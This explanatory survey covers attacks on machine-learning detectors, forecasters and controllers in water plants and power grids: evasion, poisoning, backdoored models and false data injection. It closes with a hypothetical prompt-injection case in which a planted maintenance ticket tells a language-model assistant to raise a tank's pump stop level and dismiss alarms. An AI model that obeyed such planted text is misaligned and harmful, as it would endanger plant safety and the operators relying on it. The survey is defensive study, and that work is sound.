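*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors, ten on SWaT recordings and four on BATADAL. The intruder can falsify sensors but not actuators. It does not know how the detector works, but can submit readings and see whether they raise an alert. The main attack shifts related sensors together so that they still appear to agree, and keeps the version that produces the most wrong answers from the detector. Each shift is only 1% of the range the sensor covered in that batch of readings.

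Recall fell to 0.01% or less for ten of the 14 detectors. Among those ten, a random forest had previously found 98% of attack samples and an LSTM autoencoder had found 80%.

Two detectors kept a recall of 98% or more, but neither would be much use to an operator. One was a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between normal and attack data. Its recall was 100%, but its precision was 12%, the same as the share of attacks in the data, so it flagged everything. The other, a neural network with a smoothing filter, kept a recall of 98%, but its precision implies that it flagged about 37% of normal samples. The benchmark deliberately causes these false alarms by altering normal readings too, in order to wear operators out. The remaining two detectors kept a recall of 37%.

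A third CNN result seems to contradict Kravchik and Shabtai directly. Recall fell from 99% to zero for one of the ten detectors, and Ghosh and colleagues cite Kravchik and Shabtai's paper as its source. But Kravchik and Shabtai reported a recall of only 79% for their own CNN on SWaT, so the two versions probably differ in setup or training. The benchmark also does not test whether the altered readings would still have the intended physical effect.

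Eight of the detectors ended up wrong on more than 99% of all samples, normal and attack alike, which is surprising for changes of 1%. In the algorithm Ghosh and colleagues published, the search does not reset its best result when it moves to a new batch. If their software works the same way, readings that fool the detector in one batch could replace those in later batches, and the scores would greatly overstate the effect of small changes. Someone should check this before operators rely on the figures.

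The attack also assumes generous access to the detector. It needs roughly one query per sensor for every batch, and in a live plant each query could set off an alarm in the control room. An intruder could avoid that risk with a private copy of the detector, but that is far more than black-box access. When the attacker instead developed the false readings on a trained imitation of the detector, the random forest still detected about 71% of attack samples.

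False readings developed for one detector often worked on another. In three of the four pairs of detectors that Ghosh and colleagues tested, between 74% and 96% of the false readings also worked on the second detector. In the fourth pair, where one detector used a series of readings and the other used readings from a single moment, only 12% did.

### Delaying messages instead of falsifying them

Some detectors examine network traffic, with or without sensor values. An intruder who rewrites messages risks producing invalid ones, but delaying a message leaves its contents intact. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) studied an intruder who mainly delays messages, aiming to wear out valves and spoil the product gradually without causing a sudden accident.

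The researchers built a liquid-mixing testbed with a commercial Siemens PLC and industrial network equipment. They assume the intruder has compromised the PLC, the input and output modules connected to it, or the link between them. Two models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then run the attack. One decides when to act and how long to delay messages, and the other chooses which messages to delay. Both earn rewards for disturbing the process and for being hard to detect.

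The team tested the attack on five types of neural-network detector. The reduction in recall depended on what the intruder knew:

| Intruder's knowledge of the detector | Reduction in recall |
|---|---|
| Black-box | 17% to 28% |
| Grey-box | 29% to 69% |
| White-box | up to 99.95% |

The white-box figure is the most striking, but it applies only to an attacker who has complete knowledge of the detector, including the features it uses. The black-box range is closer to what an outsider could achieve, and in that range the detectors keep most of their recall. Pasikhani and colleagues did not test detectors that check fixed physical rules, such as the balance between flow and level.

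The researchers expect the method to transfer most easily to blending, dosing and filtration, where small delays can pass for normal variation. They consider safety loops and fast-moving machinery harder targets, because a delay of even a few milliseconds may be noticeable. At our tank, delaying the stop command by 30 seconds adds only a centimetre of water, and an overflow would take a delay of 50 minutes. An intruder could do more damage by making the pump start and stop more often than necessary, which shortens the pump's life without bringing the water near the rim. But wear takes weeks or months to build up, and a detector that keeps most of its recall would have many chances to raise an alarm in that time.

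## What happens when a detector learns from corrupted data?

An intruder who cannot hide from a detector may instead try to change what it accepts as normal. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) write that intruders have a motive to poison training data because they can seldom do much physical damage while evading a neural detector. Training data can also be corrupted by accident. In one set of experiments, attack readings equal to 1% of the normal training data were enough to ruin some of the best detectors but hardly affected several simpler ones.

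### How bad readings reach the training data

To train a detector for our tank, an engineer might export six months of readings from the historian, cut out the hours when something was wrong, merge the files and treat the rest as normal. Ozbek and colleagues point out that errors can enter at every step. An intruder in the historian, or a faulty conversion program, can alter stored readings without changing how many there are. Someone may merge a clean export with one from a security exercise and lose the labels that marked the staged attacks.

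Mislabelling an attack period is probably the easiest mistake to make. Staff may never have noticed the attack, or they may cut the wrong hours from the training data. If the historian uses universal time and the incident log uses local time, an engineer can remove an hour of normal data and keep the attack. These errors don't disturb the running process, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for them.

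In automatic retraining, software periodically adds recent readings, including any from a compromised sensor, to the training data without an engineer's involvement. Data from outside sources can also be corrupted before it arrives. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) considers organisations that train private forecasting models on public or purchased datasets that an attacker has already poisoned.

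### How the idea of normal widens

Bad readings can raise the alarm threshold even if the model learns nothing from them. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 100 hours of supposedly normal operation, but two of those hours contain an unnoticed attack with the highest scores. The top 1% covers only one hour's worth of scores, so if the intruder repeats the attack, the detector will flag about half of it.

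Corrupted data can also change the model itself, by an amount that depends on how the model uses its training data. Suppose 1% of the training readings are 100 centimetres too low. If a detector compares each new reading with the average of its training data, that average falls by 1 centimetre, so a reading that is 100 centimetres too low still looks 99 centimetres too low. A detector that instead compares each new reading with the most similar training readings finds an almost exact match for the faulty one, so it measures almost no error.

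### Eleven detectors, three kinds of contamination

Ozbek and colleagues tested this on the SWaT recordings. They trained each of their eleven detectors on clean normal data and then on versions contaminated in three ways:

- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack readings, labelled as normal.
- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack readings that lie closest to the average normal reading.
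- **Feature noise** adds small random errors to some of the normal readings.

The contamination equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. In the full training set, 1% is about 46 minutes of attack readings added to 77 hours of normal ones. The table shows each detector's F1 score with clean training data and in its worst condition. A program that flagged every second of data as an attack would score about 0.22.

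| Detector | What it compares a reading with | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based detector | Directions to nearby training readings | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training readings | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | The fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.648 |
| Sequence autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of 30 successive sets of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.442 |
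| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one set of readings | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based detector | Eight clusters of training readings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.182 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | A centre calculated without the most extreme readings | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.126 |
| Support vector machine | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | A linear reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.045 |
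| Histogram | How common each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the data | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.000 |

Random injection did the most damage, and the damage appeared at low rates. At a 1% injection rate, F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.40 for the local outlier factor, from 0.85 to 0.34 for nearest neighbours, from 0.87 to 0.31 for the angle-based detector and from 0.88 to 0.44 for the sequence autoencoder. The plain autoencoder's F1 declined more gradually and was lowest at 10%.

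The three detectors with the largest losses all compare a reading with its neighbours, and under some conditions they missed more than 70% of attack seconds. Nearest neighbours scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training reading, so five similar attack readings in the training data can be enough to make an attack look normal. Detectors that summarise the whole dataset, such as the histogram, changed little because a value found in 1% of the data is still rare.

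Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low levels but severe for the neighbour-based detectors at 10%. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but the typical error was only 15% of each sensor's normal variation and had no consistent direction. The result therefore may not apply to larger errors or to a sensor that reads steadily low.

Stability alone is a poor reason to choose a detector. Contamination did not lower the isolation forest's score, but it had already missed 42% of attack seconds with clean data. Principal component analysis is the better choice on these figures, since it scored higher after the worst contamination than the isolation forest did without any.

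However, Ozbek and colleagues did not test attacks designed to do as much damage as possible. They cite earlier research in which Rubinstein and others distorted detectors based on principal component analysis, so the method may be less stable against a deliberate attacker than it was in this study. They also used only one dataset and tuned some detectors much more than others. They set every threshold with clean data, but a mistake in a real export would probably corrupt the data used to set thresholds too.

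The tests probably also exaggerate the damage because, for most detectors, the injected readings and the test readings came from the same attacks, sometimes only a second apart. A single mislabelled period at a waterworks would contain one attack, so the detector might miss a repeat of that attack while still recognising others.

### Leading a detector astray in small steps

Kravchik and colleagues studied an autoencoder that engineers retrain periodically on new readings. The intruder controls one sensor, whose false values reach both the PLC and the detector, the harder position for hiding an attack in the previous section. Because the retraining uses only readings that raised no alarm, the intruder has to change the false values gradually, going only as far as possible without triggering an alarm and then waiting for the next retraining. The retrained model must also still classify ordinary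 readings as normal, or a burst of false alarms would expose the intruder.

Suppose our detector also reads a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, which gives a second estimate of the water level. The detector learns the usual gap between the two estimates, initially zero, and raises an alarm if the current gap differs from the usual one by more than 10 centimetres. An intruder makes the level sensor read 10 centimetres low, and after the next retraining that becomes the usual gap. The intruder can then make the sensor read 20 centimetres low, and after nine retrainings a metre low. The PLC now lets the water rise to 5 metres, the rim of the tank, before it stops the pump.

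The team tried to hide seven SWaT attacks, each of which falsified a tank level. Their simpler method, which moves in steps towards the intended false reading, hid all seven when the detector examined two successive readings at a time, and six when it examined 10 to 30. Hiding an attack took between one and 39 poisoned sequences.

Loose thresholds made this easier. For four of the attacks, the detector tolerated errors of up to a fifth of a signal's range, which would be a metre on our tank's sensor. The researchers found that a limit a quarter that size would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. Halving the limit made several attacks harder to hide and some impossible. The detectors also monitored only three or four signals each, compared with 51 in the full dataset.

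The intruder needed complete knowledge of the model. When Kravchik and colleagues developed false readings against the autoencoder and tried them on a convolutional network, all 70 attempts failed, although the readings did shrink the second detector's residuals. On artificial signals, the intruder often needed several times as much false data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much data takes a long time, during which an operator might notice the attack or ordinary changes in the plant might undo its effect.

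A live process makes poisoning harder still, because the controllers react to every false reading. The team showed this with the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. Controllers compensated for small falsifications, while large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown. The researchers had to train two more models, one to predict how other readings would respond and one to predict whether a false reading would shut the plant down too soon. With these models, they needed 4 to 11 poisoned sequences to hide each of their four attacks. The detector raised no alarms in three cases, and in the fourth it raised them just before the shutdown, too late to help. A real intruder would need a similarly good simulation of the target plant.

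Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tried to repeat the poisoning on BATADAL but could not match the original results. They then used the original SWaT models and data to test whether poison prepared for one attack would hide another, and it did in 26 of 42 combinations. An intruder therefore has to know fairly well, months ahead, which attack the poison should conceal.

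### Retrain or drift

An operator could prevent gradual poisoning by never retraining the detector, but it would then become outdated, like the four detectors that flagged most normal seconds as anomalous in a later SWaT recording. Kravchik and colleagues mention an industrial boiler whose operators had to retrain a prediction model because the way fuel entered the boiler kept changing.

Keeping old data in the training set limits how far an intruder can shift the detector, but it also keeps the detector from fully adapting to real changes in the equipment. Suppose that the original clean recording from the tank always makes up half of the training data and that the detector learns the average gap between its two instruments. When the false gap reaches 20 centimetres, the detector learns a usual gap of 10 and tolerates 10 more, so the intruder cannot widen the gap further without raising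 an alarm. But if the level sensor ages until it reads 30 centimetres low, the detector learns a gap of 15. The remaining 15 exceeds its tolerance of 10, so it raises alarms however often engineers retrain it. Any rule that uses only these readings will treat the intruder and the ageing sensor alike. To tell them apart, an engineer needs other information, such as a manual measurement of the water level.

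Kravchik and colleagues tried mixing old and new readings at random. The intruder needed more poisoned sequences but still succeeded, perhaps because the old data by then included earlier false readings.

They had more success changing the detector. Besides tightening the threshold, they made it examine longer stretches of readings, which lowered its F1 on SWaT from 0.85 to about 0.83. They also ran two detectors side by side, one for short stretches and one for long. For the larger of two attacks on artificial signals, the intruder needed 62 poisoned sequences against the pair, compared with eight and five against the detectors separately. These measures make poisoning slower and easier to notice, but it remains possible.

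### Models that arrive with a backdoor

Vendors often train detectors on data from the customer's plant, so a dishonest employee or an intruder at the vendor could insert a backdoor. Walita and colleagues built detectors with such backdoors for BATADAL. Each learned to treat a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in the network as a sign of normal operation. An intruder who later reports that combination to the detector can hide an attack without having predicted the attack's effects.

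The most effective backdoor cut the detector's average recall across 14 attacks from 58% to 19%, and the detector missed two attacks completely. On test data without the trigger, accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%. Recall on that data fell more, from 60% to about 47%, but a customer without a clean version of the model would not know that 60% was possible.

The 19% result requires control over all 12 pump and valve states that the detector receives. When the intruder controlled only the states from one PLC, average recall was still 52%. A simple rule would expose this type of trigger by flagging any combination of the 12 states that did not occur in the training data, which contained only 88 of the 4,096 possible combinations. The rule would also flag legitimate new combinations, but an engineer could check those.

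A less conspicuous trigger uses a relationship between sensors. In *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*, presented in December 2025, Kim, Kim and Euom chose two SWaT flow meters whose readings normally rise and fall together. They trained a model to accept readings that move in opposite directions, and they report a high success rate. An engineer could write a rule for this pair too, but the researchers chose it arbitrarily, so a defender would not know which relationship to check.

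Forecasting models can carry backdoors as well. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict conditions such as solar output in simulated local power grids. The forecasts looked nearly normal until a trigger appeared in the input. When the task was to schedule power at the lowest cost, costs were 1.3% above the best possible schedule with a clean model and 18.5% above it with the triggered backdoor. In the same team's tests of *BadTime* (2025), an earlier backdoor method for long-range forecasts, costs were 15% above the best possible schedule. In a separate voltage-control task, the share of readings outside the permitted range rose from 0.1% to 0.8%.

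These are mostly financial losses rather than blackouts, but they would be hard to trace. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did no better than guessing at recognising the poisoned data. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the model's internals, yet in their experiments the same party trains the model and develops the trigger. That setup fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who can only contribute data.

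Existing defences offer buyers little help. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 methods from other kinds of model and tested them on forecasters, using public data such as traffic and weather records. The three that inspect inputs during operation performed close to chance or worse. Of the ten that work on the training data or the model, only four gave partial protection, and all four needed a set of data known to be clean. The methods struggle partly because the attacker corrupts only some of the signals, which makes the traces hard to find among the healthy ones.

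TimeGuard learns from individual signals that appear reliable instead of accepting or rejecting whole samples. In its developers' tests, forecasts made with the attacker's trigger present were about twice as far from the attacker's target as under the best older defence, and error on clean input rose by less than 5%. TimeGuard works during training, so an honest vendor can use it against poisoned data, but it does not protect a waterworks whose vendor is dishonest.

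## How can false data mislead models that estimate, forecast or control?

Software in a grid's control centre estimates quantities that nobody measures directly, demand forecasts help decide which power stations start up, and researchers are testing machine-learning controllers that operate equipment. False inputs can mislead all three. In simulations, they have shifted a grid's estimated state without setting off a bad-data alarm and changed a demand forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. But on a simulated grid with normal safety margins, even an extremely well-informed attacker could not overload a line unless a separate outage also occurred.

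### A false state that fits every meter

A bus is a junction in a grid where lines, generators and customers connect. In the simplest model, the grid's state consists of the voltage angle at each bus, and the differences between these angles determine how much power flows along each line. State estimation works the angles out from meter readings, using the relation

z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of *m* readings, *x* the list of *n* unknown angles and *e* the meters' random errors. *H* is a table with one row per meter, which gives the reading that each meter should show for any given state. Grids have more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly check one another. The software chooses the estimate *x̂* that fits them best, using weights *W* that favour the more accurate meters:

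x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The software then compares the actual readings with those the estimate implies, and reports bad data if the overall size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

If two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, *H* is a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of their readings.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
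| 12 and 10 | 11 | 1 and −1 |
| 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 |

If two meters measure the same quantity and both read 10, an attacker who adds 2 to only one of them leaves a residual, because the readings no longer agree. Adding 2 to both moves the estimate to 12 and leaves no residual, because the false readings are identical to accurate measurements of 12.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same trick works on a whole grid. The attacker picks any error *c* for the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

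x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. No choice of threshold helps, since readings that passed the check before the attack also pass it afterwards.

The attacker may not need to control many meters. In the 2011 journal version, on a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed to control 10 meters in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable. An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always find an attack of this kind. In the two-meter example, *m* − *n* is 1, so the attacker needs to control both meters.

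Knowing *H* is harder because it depends on which lines are in service. That changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Liu and colleagues also used a linear approximation of power flow, and an attack built on it can leave a residual in the fuller equations that many operators use. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated grid with 14 buses. Attacks based on the approximation passed the check that uses the full equations only when the attacker knew at least half of the network's layout, and an attack based on partial knowledge could be easier to detect than a crude one. An attacker who knew the full equations shifted one angle by 4 degrees without triggering any bad-data flags.

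Past readings may partly replace this knowledge. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from historical measurements how power flow relates to voltage, then generates false readings for the channels that an attacker controls. The network scored 18.69% on its developers' combined measure of stealth and impact, compared with 5.61% for the best competing attack. Someone who copies a control centre's historian could therefore use the data to train such an attack.

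### What a learned detector can still notice

State estimation uses conventional statistics, but researchers have proposed machine-learning detectors for the attacks it misses. A detector that uses only the residual can't catch these attacks, because they don't change it. Hoque and colleagues found that a random forest given both residuals and simulated message data caught 6% of them, the same as its false-alarm rate. Message headers don't help either, because the false value is in the message body. On real traffic from a grid-control protocol, a detector that used only headers caught 87% of replay attacks but 11% of attacks that changed a reported value.

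The readings themselves are more useful for detecting false data, because a shifted state, though physically possible, may be unusual for that grid. The team trained a random forest on readings from 1,200 normal and 1,200 falsified states, and it distinguished them with an F1 score of 0.97, averaged over the two classes.

They then used a search program to find the state error *c* least likely to trigger the detector. The score fell to 0.33, which a program would get by labeling everything normal in a test with equal numbers of each class. The search set a maximum error but no minimum, so some of the successful attacks may have been harmless. In a second version, the attacker had to achieve a meaningful error on a chosen bus and could exploit lines without meters. The detector caught 26% of those attacks, and 53% after the team retrained it on examples of such evasions.

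These detectors are harder to attack than image classifiers because the usual method, making small changes to many inputs, breaks the physical relations between readings. According to the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), the residual check catches such changes before they are large enough to fool the detector reliably. Successful attackers instead start with false data that already pass the residual check and adjust them to fool the detector too.

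Neural networks did little better than the random forest against attacks that respect the physics. In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 evasive samples for each of four test grids, with up to 300 buses. An ordinary network caught 30% to 40% of them, and one trained on evasive examples caught 59% to 64%. Adding randomly generated extra inputs raised detection to between 92% and 96%, but the attacker knew everything about the model except these inputs. Adding zeros instead worked about as well, at 93% to 95%. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the attacker not knowing about the extra inputs, and the researchers left tests against attackers who adapt to them for future work.

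An attacker can also introduce the error slowly, as in the gradual attack on our tank. Hoque and colleagues compared two tests that track the estimated state over time. One forecasts the next estimate from the recent trend and adds up the forecast errors. The other learns which combinations of angles occur in normal operation and measures how far the current combination is from those. The table shows the share of 50 attacks that each test detected.

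| False change per step | Trend test, 14 buses | Combination test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Combination test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test gradually adjusts to a slow drift until the drift counts as the new trend. The combination test depends on the size of the accumulated error, not how fast it grew, yet it missed half of the slowest attacks on the larger grid, where estimates are noisier. An attacker could also evade it by falsifying many buses together so that the combination still resembles past ones. The study used artificial demand patterns, and real demand may be harder to learn.

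### Falsified weather and the demand forecast

Large power stations can take hours to start, so grid operators decide a day ahead which ones to run. Shortly before delivery, they adjust the output of those already running. A demand forecast that is too low can leave the grid short of generators late in the day, and one that is too high wastes fuel. Forecasting doesn't use *H* or the substation meters, and one important input, the weather, usually comes from outside the company.

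Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, studied attackers who could change only the temperatures in an online weather feed and did not know the forecasting model's parameters. Such an attacker can use a substitute model, or query the real one, to work out which temperatures to change. Temperature errors of 4°F (about 2°C) lowered the demand forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. In simulation, a falsified forecast left a 1,500-megawatt generator switched off, and some customers lost power.

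Attackers may be able to corrupt a forecast before it reaches the utility that uses it. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that carefully altered observations can change forecasts of extreme weather from AI models such as GenCast, while the input data keep nearly the same statistical properties. A utility that checks that its feed comes from the weather service would not notice, because the service itself would be sending the wrong forecast.

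Timing matters as well as size. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied forecasts that engineers use to restore power after a blackout. Operators reconnect customers in stages, often from small local generators and batteries with little to spare. Demand is also unusually high at first, because every heater and refrigerator that has been off comes on at once. The researchers describe this surge as

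P(t) = P₀ × (1 + *a* × e^(−(*t* − *t*₀)/τ))

where *P₀* is normal demand, *a* the size of the initial surge, *t₀* the moment of reconnection and *τ* the time over which the surge fades.

Suppose a district normally draws 1.2 megawatts, the surge on reconnection adds 50%, and local generators can supply 1.6 megawatts. Reconnecting the district would require 1.8 megawatts, so a careful planner would wait. If falsified weather data lowers the forecast of normal demand to 1 megawatt, the planner expects to need only 1.5 megawatts and reconnects the district, and the generators cannot meet the load. On a national grid, an error of 0.2 megawatts would be negligible compared with the daily variation in demand.

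Chao and colleagues developed an attack that changes only the few weather values that most influence the forecast, then checked whether the resulting restoration plan would work under the true demand. On a simulated 123-bus feeder (a local distribution network), some stages of restoration became impossible because supply could not match demand or generators could not change their output fast enough.

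Factories face a milder version of this problem when they move production to hours when electricity is cheap. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tested attacks on the price forecast that guides these decisions. Larger changes to the input data caused larger errors but were easier to spot, and the researchers put the limit for a stealthy attack at a rate of 0.1. They set that limit by looking at plots of the altered inputs, so an automatic check might catch smaller changes.

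### Controllers that learn by trial and error

One common type of controller trained by reinforcement learning scores each available action by its estimated future reward and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose such a controller at our tank scores "stop the pump" at 5.1 and "keep running" at 5.0. A false reading that lowers the first score by 0.2 reverses the decision. When scores are this close, either action may be almost equally good, so an attacker who wants to do damage has to find moments when the wrong action matters or continue the deception for many steps.

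*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies such attacks to a controller that manages voltage in a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations, batteries and adjustable transformers. The researchers trained one version on clean readings and two on falsified ones, then compared their rewards and voltages under attack. They drew the test conditions from only three basic patterns of demand, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the controllers would perform on unusual days. The backdoored forecasts described earlier give a rough idea of what can happen when a voltage controller is misled.

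Other researchers train controllers to reroute power by changing connections inside substations. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its test controllers struggled in adversarial settings on a simulated 14-bus grid. The usual adversary in that simulator disconnects lines rather than falsifying readings. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more realistic set of tests, developed with grid operators and including their safety constraints. It finds that standard learning methods still have difficulty controlling grids even without an attacker. Most of these controllers are still research prototypes, so we have hardly any evidence of how much power or money a working grid would lose if one were attacked.

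### An attacker who plans several steps ahead

A plant may contain several models, each used in a different situation. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask which model an attacker should deceive, and when. They treat the plant as a state machine, which is a list of operating states with the actions that lead from one to another. In state *s*, the attacker tries to make the plant take action *a†*, and succeeds with probability *α*. If the attempt fails, the plant does what it would have done anyway, choosing each action *a* with probability *P*(*a*|*s*). The chance of moving to state *s′* is therefore

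α × [1 if *a†* leads to *s′*, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) × (the total *P*(*a*|*s*) of the actions that lead to *s′*)

The attacker earns a reward of 1 in the target state, and a discount factor *γ* below 1 makes later rewards worth less. The attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, a standard planning problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. Its solution is a policy that gives the attacker's best action in every state.

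Suppose that our waterworks has three states. In Normal, it controls the pump using all its instruments. In Backup, it relies on fewer instruments because a model has reported a broken sensor. In Stopped, the attacker's target, the pump is off. The attacker's chances are:

- Normal to Stopped directly: 5%
- Normal to Backup, by faking a sensor fault: 60%
- Backup to Stopped: 50%

After a failed attempt in Normal, the plant stays in Normal. After one in Backup, staff restore Normal operation.

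Let *V* be the value of a state to the attacker, with *γ* = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 on reaching Stopped. For repeated direct attempts, *V*(Normal) = 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × *V*(Normal)), which gives 0.31. The route through Backup requires two equations:

V(Normal) = 0.9 × (0.6 × V(Backup) + 0.4 × V(Normal))

V(Backup) = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × V(Normal))

These give 0.61 for Normal and 0.73 for Backup, so the attacker should fake the sensor fault first. That route takes 5.3 steps on average, compared with 20 for direct attempts.

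Now suppose that engineers improve the model used in Backup, so that deceiving it works only 5% of the time. The indirect route is then worth 0.14 from Normal, and the attacker should switch to direct attempts. Changing Backup alone has changed the best attack in Normal. Choi and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car. A rarely used backup mode can therefore be the best place for a defender to spend money. In this example, improving it makes the attack take almost four times as long.

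The model's assumptions favor the attacker, who knows the whole state machine and every probability and faces no consequences for failure. If staff instead discover the attacker after one in five failed attempts, the chance of ever reaching Stopped in the original plant falls from certainty to 68%. With the improved Backup model, it falls to 21%.

The researchers call the paper work in progress. They report no field test, and they have not yet modelled attempts that trigger an action nobody intended. The probabilities would be hard to estimate for a real plant because they depend on its models, sensors and staff.

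### From a wrong number to an outage

A wrong estimate causes harm only if it changes what the grid does. Operators of most large grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one line or generator. They use software to simulate each possible loss, and set the generators' output so that none would push the grid past those limits.

In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether false data could get past these margins on a simulated Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They first tried attacks designed with the simplified model of grid operation common in earlier research. The attacker expected to overload a transformer running at 77% of its limit, but the flow through it did not change. The dispatch software follows more constraints than the attacker's model, and the false data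 did not affect the ones that determined its decision.

The team then gave the attacker complete knowledge of the dispatch software. Still, nothing overloaded while all equipment was working, even when the attacker could falsify demand by up to 90%. The attacks overloaded eight of 25 components that would run close to their limits after an outage elsewhere, and only if that outage happened. Most of these overloads were below 10%, which a line can carry for some time before it overheats and disconnects.

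Such attacks also need access to far more than the 10 meters that are enough to make one estimate wrong. For one of the overloads, the attacker had to falsify the state at 250 buses and to control measurements at more than 800, which the researchers describe as almost half of the system.

Chu and colleagues add that an attacker who can cause the necessary outage could simply disconnect more lines and would not need false data. The intruders who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers directly. But a patient attacker could wait for a storm to cause the outage. In one simulation, the operator's screen wrongly showed that the grid could survive any single outage, which makes an ordinary line failure more dangerous.

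Reserves offer similar protection against false forecasts. Large grids normally keep enough spare generation to cover the sudden loss of their biggest unit, which may supply over 1,000 megawatts. The forecast error in Chen, Tan and Zhang's study is about that size, so a large grid might well absorb it by paying for more expensive power. But reserve covering a forecast error is not available if a generator then fails. Operators may also notice that demand is well above the forecast and start other units in time.

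The Texas result comes from one simulated grid that started with no heavily loaded lines, and a grid under strain has less spare capacity. The result also does not apply to a feeder that engineers are restarting after a blackout, where there may be no spare generator. Liu and colleagues pointed out that experienced staff might recognise an attack from its odd results, but this offers no protection if a learned controller acts on the estimate before anyone has looked at it.

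## What openings do language models and AI agents create in a plant?

The attacks described so far depend mostly on false numbers from a sensor, a historian or a weather feed. A language model also takes in text, so an attacker who cannot tamper with those sources may still influence a plant by writing something the model will read. In recent experiments, planted text switched on a pump in a mock control system, and manipulative messages led teams of models to lose safety functions in a simulated nuclear plant. How well these methods would work in a real plant depends largely on what the model can access.

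### From a maintenance ticket to a pump command

Suppose our waterworks lets contractors file maintenance tickets through a web form, and an assistant built on a language model searches the tickets when staff ask a question. An attacker files a routine-looking ticket about the tank's level sensor. One passage in it instructs the model to say that the sensor reads a metre too high and that the pump's stop level should therefore be 5 metres.

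The planted passage has no effect until a technician asks the assistant why the tank never fills completely. The assistant retrieves the ticket because it concerns the same sensor, and the model receives the passage along with the technician's question. If the model follows the passage, it recommends a stop level of 5 metres. The technician must make the change if the assistant can only answer questions, but an assistant with a software tool for writing set points may make it itself. Once the stop level was changed, the pump would run until the water reached the rim, unless the float switch cut its power first.

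According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can influence which tool a model selects, what values it supplies and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. At the tank, the model might write a set point when it only needed to read one, enter 5 metres instead of 4, or dismiss a high-level alarm as a known sensor fault. Dismissing the alarm could help a saboteur who has already compromised the pump by other means.

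If the ticket falsely states that the sensor reads high, it can produce the same advice without containing an instruction, and a filter that looks for instructions will not catch it. The false statement could fool a human reader too, although a technician might remember testing the sensor last week.

Outsiders can add text to more of a plant's records than its staff may expect. Suppliers send manuals, for example, and contractors send emails. Some servers also record the username from every failed login, so someone who never logs in can still leave a few words in a log that an AI assistant later summarises.

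### Three levels of access

| System | What it can reach | What planted text can cause | What must happen before the process changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading assistant | Manuals, tickets, logs, exported data | Bad advice | A person acts on the advice |
| Programming assistant | Draft controller code | An unsafe program | An engineer accepts the code and loads it |
| Agent connected to live systems | Tools that send commands | A command | Nothing, unless someone has added an approval step or a separate check |

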